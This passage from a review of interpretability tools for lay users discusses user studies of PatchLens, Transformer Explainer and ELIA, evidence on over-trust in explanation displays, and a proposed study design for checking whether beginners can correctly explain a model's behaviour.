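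Ready-made components could reduce the amount of new code that needs checking. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) provides steps for recording activations, patching, steering and measuring the results, which a programmer or an agent can combine in a short list. The software stops if a step lacks the input it needs or receives the wrong type of data. It doesn't check whether the experiment makes sense, so it would run a comparison between England and France in which the prompts also differed in length, or a steering test with no control.

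The user can judge the experiment's design without reading any code by having the agent write down its prediction before running the experiment, as in the steering protocol. If every possible result would support the explanation, the experiment is faulty even if the code is correct.

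## How well people without training do with these tools

The evidence on how beginners use these tools comes mainly from studies of PatchLens, Transformer Explainer and ELIA. Most participants used a tool once, for an hour or two, and answered questions straight afterwards.

### A workshop and a pilot

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. The students used a code notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, then each explored a question of their own. Ten finished, and nine of those found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. For example, the student testing rhymes saw near-rhymes in the middle layers before the model produced a real one.

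The students couldn't turn these observations into general claims. The student who had looked for gender stereotypes in job titles didn't know how to draw firm conclusions from the result. Another wrote so many versions of a prompt that they didn't have time to read all the charts. The students had little trouble thinking of questions and writing single prompts, but struggled to design a set of prompts that could confirm or refute an idea.

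The students who were most confident at the start that they could explain how a model produces text left less confident. Lincroft and colleagues see the drop as a more realistic self-assessment, because these students were making competent observations. Several others had no opinion of the logit lens or trusted it because they trusted the people running the workshop.

The pilot tested the first complete version of PatchLens on ten philosophy students from a later year, who had two hours and a worksheet. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. The average was 51.9, well below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability, and individual scores ranged from 32.5 to 75. Nine people are too few for a precise score, but the students' comments clearly indicated that they couldn't find their way around the tool without outside guidance. The team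 responded by building in a walkthrough.

### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people with no formal background in AI through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They analysed results from 61 people, 32 of whom used PatchLens with a guided tutorial. The other 29 used Transformer Explainer, which shows the parts of GPT-2 but doesn't let users change its internal states. A programmer with no AI training could have qualified.

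| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers (out of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Topics where self-rating exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The 13 multiple-choice questions covered nine topics about how language models produce text. Guessing would average 3.25 correct answers, and both groups did much better than that.

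PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher. Because the interval includes zero, the study doesn't show that Transformer Explainer teaches more, or that the two tools teach equally well. To show that they teach equally well, the researchers would have had to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, say anything under one point, and then find an interval entirely between −1 and 1. This interval allows for a Transformer Explainer advantage of 2.78 points, which is more than a fifth of the test. PatchLens is unlikely to have taught much more, since the interval limits its advantage to about a third of a point.

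With 61 participants, the study was too small to settle the matter, because it could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 points or more. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so reliably detecting a difference of 1.22 points would take about (2.20 / 1.22)² ≈ 3.3 times as many people, or roughly 200.

The difference may also have causes other than the teaching. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI to begin with. One question, which accounts for a quarter of the gap, used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. When Lincroft and colleagues put back six people they had excluded, mostly for giving inconsistent answers about their AI background, the gap shrank to 0.54 points. Neither group was tested beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

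### What people did with their own prompts

The groups differed most clearly in how many prompts they wrote. PatchLens users ran 211 prompts that weren't among the tool's examples, compared with 27 for Transformer Explainer users. All but one of those 27 only added words to the tool's default sentence.

The design of the tools explains part of this. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial repeatedly suggests trying one of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example.

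PatchLens users mostly kept the form of the tutorial's questions and changed the content. The tutorial shows that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, using an example in which the user claims to have mentioned a favourite colour earlier. One participant rewrote this example to ask about a favourite kind of pet. Fourteen people made up their own arithmetic patterns, and 12 asked for facts, such as the capital of Australia.

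This is encouraging, because "the capital of australia is" makes the answer the next token, as a trace requires. Good examples may be enough to teach beginners to write such prompts. But Lincroft and colleagues don't report how many people made a successful patch or chose a well-matched second prompt. The philosophy students would probably have had more trouble with those steps.

PatchLens users also found the session less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users did. Ten of the 32 PatchLens users rated the demand below 7, compared with two of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The differences in usability, engagement and ease of following the explanations were too uncertain to interpret. Both tools scored below the usability benchmark. PatchLens scored 59.1, which was higher than in the pilot, but the improvement may not be due to the redesign, since the participants and setting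 were different.

In their written comments, about a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and still doubted that it had worked. About 45% of Transformer Explainer users complained about jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with about 10% of PatchLens users.

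Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens moves the difficulty from the material to the interface. This is only partly convincing, because the PatchLens tutorial uses very little technical vocabulary, which gave users less jargon to complain about. More PatchLens users (38%) than users of the other tool (24%) also had trouble understanding what the rows, cells or values meant, which is arguably a difficulty with the material. The comments were also hard to classify, and the two researchers who sorted them agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

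### Feeling informed and being informed

After the test, participants rated how well they could explain each of the nine topics. Lincroft and colleagues converted these ratings to the same scale as the test scores:

rescaled rating = (rating − 1) / 4

If a self-rating of 3 out of 5 counts as 50%, PatchLens users rated themselves an average of 4.8 percentage points above their accuracy, and Transformer Explainer users rated themselves 10.5 points below theirs.

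Converting the self-ratings to percentages is only a convention, because someone who chooses 3 out of 5 isn't claiming to get half the questions right. It's safer to compare the two groups, which rated themselves almost equally even though PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67%. Fifteen of the 61 people gave the same rating for every topic, so their ratings couldn't show which topics they had misunderstood. Still, in both groups, people who rated themselves higher overall tended to score higher.

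In the 2026 version of *Transformer Explainer* (2024), Cho, Kim and colleagues compared their tool with a popular blog post and a series of videos. Ninety people who knew little about generative AI each studied one of the three for up to 45 minutes, then took a seven-question quiz without notes. Transformer Explainer users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group.

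The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did, but scored as low as the blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that this may be "illusory understanding", in which a smooth narrative feels clear at the time but viewers remember little of it. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted they didn't remember the details in the quiz.

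Cho and colleagues tested only immediate recall. They also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for failing simple checks, rushing the quiz or barely using the material, so the results describe people who made an effort. Quiz scores were comparatively low on the purpose of MLPs, the one topic for which the tool had no interactive elements. Anyone who goes on to attribution graphs will need to understand MLPs, because the graphs rely on transcoders, which approximate them.

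Interactive tools don't always help. Lincroft and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Yiling Zhao and others in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. But scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including people who had no lesson, so interactivity alone can't explain the fall.

### ELIA's near-perfect scores

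Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA, a tool that adds AI-written explanations to charts and graphs, on 18 computer science undergraduates. The students answered three multiple-choice questions on each of the tool's three pages.

| Experience with language models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novice | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.98 |
| Expert | 1.00 |

The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA made comprehension easier for people with less experience.

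The study is too small to support that reading. With 18 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. A rough 95% interval around 0.30 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

The questions also seem to have been too easy. With nine questions, an average score of 0.95 means about one wrong answer for every two novices. When almost everyone gets close to full marks, a test can't reveal even large differences in understanding.

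No group saw the charts without the explanations, so the students might also have done just as well with the charts alone. They often relied on the person running the session for context, which may have raised their scores too.

The participants were novices with language models but probably had programming experience. A computer science student has probably seen graphs with nodes and arrows before, and may find ELIA's pages easier than a lawyer or teacher would.

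The interviews are more informative about feature tracing. Students felt overwhelmed by how much the main feature graph showed at once, and preferred a view that showed only the connections of one chosen feature. Like the philosophy students, they also found heatmaps confusing.

### Do people trust these displays too much?

Over-trust means trusting something more than its accuracy justifies. To detect it, a study has to compare how people respond to accurate and inaccurate displays, or at least check their conclusions against the truth. A rise in trust alone doesn't show over-trust, because the trust might be deserved.

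The older evidence comes from other kinds of models and methods. According to Lincroft and colleagues, Harmanpreet Kaur and others found in 2020 that even machine learning practitioners over-trusted interpretability tools and used them for purposes the methods didn't support. In 2022, Hendrik Schuff and others found that ordinary users misread saliency maps, which highlight the words that supposedly mattered most to a model. The users assumed that highlighted words had caused the output when the model hadn't relied on them. Someone could easily make the same mistake with an active feature in Neuronpedia.

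AI-written explanations like ELIA's may make people feel they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from common explanation methods, with and without text written by an AI model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience with such charts gained the most.

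Truss and colleagues did not measure actual understanding, so the gain could reflect better comprehension, false confidence or both. The charts explained other AI systems' decisions, not features inside a language model, but the result is still a reason to be careful with ELIA, because the people most reassured by an explanation may be the least able to spot its mistakes.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews studies that compared good and bad AI-written explanations. In one study, people who saw only misleading explanations of a model's answer trusted them as much as other people trusted genuine ones. In another, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

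*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a display closer to these tools. People wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Software then measured the model's activations and displayed how strongly they pointed towards traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Participants' own estimates differed from these measurements for 11 of the 15 traits analysed.

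The display raised people's trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. It seems to have reassured people without helping them much, though this doesn't prove they were too trusting. Karny and colleagues compared people's estimates with the activations, which can themselves be a poor guide to what the chatbot will do.

Learning how a model works may not fix the problem. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, in which a short lesson on how a model works and its limitations didn't stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the right ones. But in another study, by Clerc and others (2026), a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's responses.

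### Nobody checked the explanations

None of these studies measured whether a lay user could correctly explain why a model gave a particular answer. The 13 questions in the PatchLens test were about language models in general, such as whether a chatbot without web access looks up its facts. Someone could answer them all correctly without being able to trace anything. The vocabulary could also cause a skilled tracer to get a question wrong.

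Lincroft and colleagues asked people, before and after the session, whether they could explain why a model gave one response rather than another. More PatchLens users than Transformer Explainer users rated themselves higher afterwards, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The researchers didn't check these ratings by asking people to explain a model's response.

Studies of related tools have the same gap. In *CafGa* (2025), people with no experience of attribution methods built explanations of which parts of a text had influenced a model's output. In a separate stage, participants chose the most helpful of three explanations. This comes closest to testing lay explanations, but people can find a tidy explanation helpful even when it is wrong.

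*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a study in which people used features to investigate a model that sorts texts into categories. Participants had 30 minutes to look for features that correlated with the model's predictions and mistakes. The researchers kept the task open-ended to see how people would explore, so there was no correct answer to score them against.

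Other studies recruited people with more training. *ConceptViz* (2025), which tested a tool for exploring features, recruited 12 computer science students who had already taken part in language model research. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested how the format of a feature's description affects understanding, using 24 experts and 12 features. It included only features with accurate descriptions, which makes sense for comparing formats but means the study can't show whether people notice when a description is wrong.

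### A study that would check them

Such a study needs behaviours whose causes the researchers already know, and one way to get them is to train the causes into a model. For example, researchers could train two copies of an open model to continue the earlier prompt, "From a play written in 1600: Tell me what", with "thou".

The researchers would train one copy to respond to the year and the other to the word "play". Both would write "thou" here, but in response to different cues. The researchers would then check that the training had worked by using prompts that contain only one of the cues.

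Each participant would receive one copy without being told which, investigate it and write an explanation. They would then lose access to the model and predict its next word in 20 new cases, such as a letter from 1600 and a play from 2000. Some cases would involve interventions, such as suppressing features for dates. Scoring predictions is fairer than grading the written explanations, which may be too vague to call right or wrong.

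Three groups would show which parts of a tool help:

| Group | What participants could use |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | Their own prompts and the model's next-word probabilities |
| Graph | The same, plus an attribution graph and steering |
| Graph with AI explanation | The same as the graph group, plus a written explanation that is wrong half the time |

The group with only prompts is essential, because a careful person could find the cue by changing only the year. If the graph group did no better, looking inside the model would have added nothing to their predictions. The researchers could measure over-trust in the group with AI explanations by counting how often people accepted a wrong explanation.

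Participants would also state how confident they were in each prediction, from 0% to 100%. The researchers could then score confidence and accuracy together:

score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, so a person with a higher average would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

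To compare two groups with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the researchers would need roughly this many people in each:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If scores had a standard deviation of four correct predictions and the researchers wanted to detect a difference of two, they would need 64 people per group, or 192 in total. They should recruit people who have never programmed, not just people who are new to AI.

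Beginners would also need several sessions rather than the usual hour, because sorting a graph's features is slow even for researchers. Before recruiting anyone, the study's organisers should have an expert try the task with the same tools, in case the transcoders lack features for what the copies learned in retraining. They should also use several behaviours, since one pair of cues might be unusually easy to tell apart.
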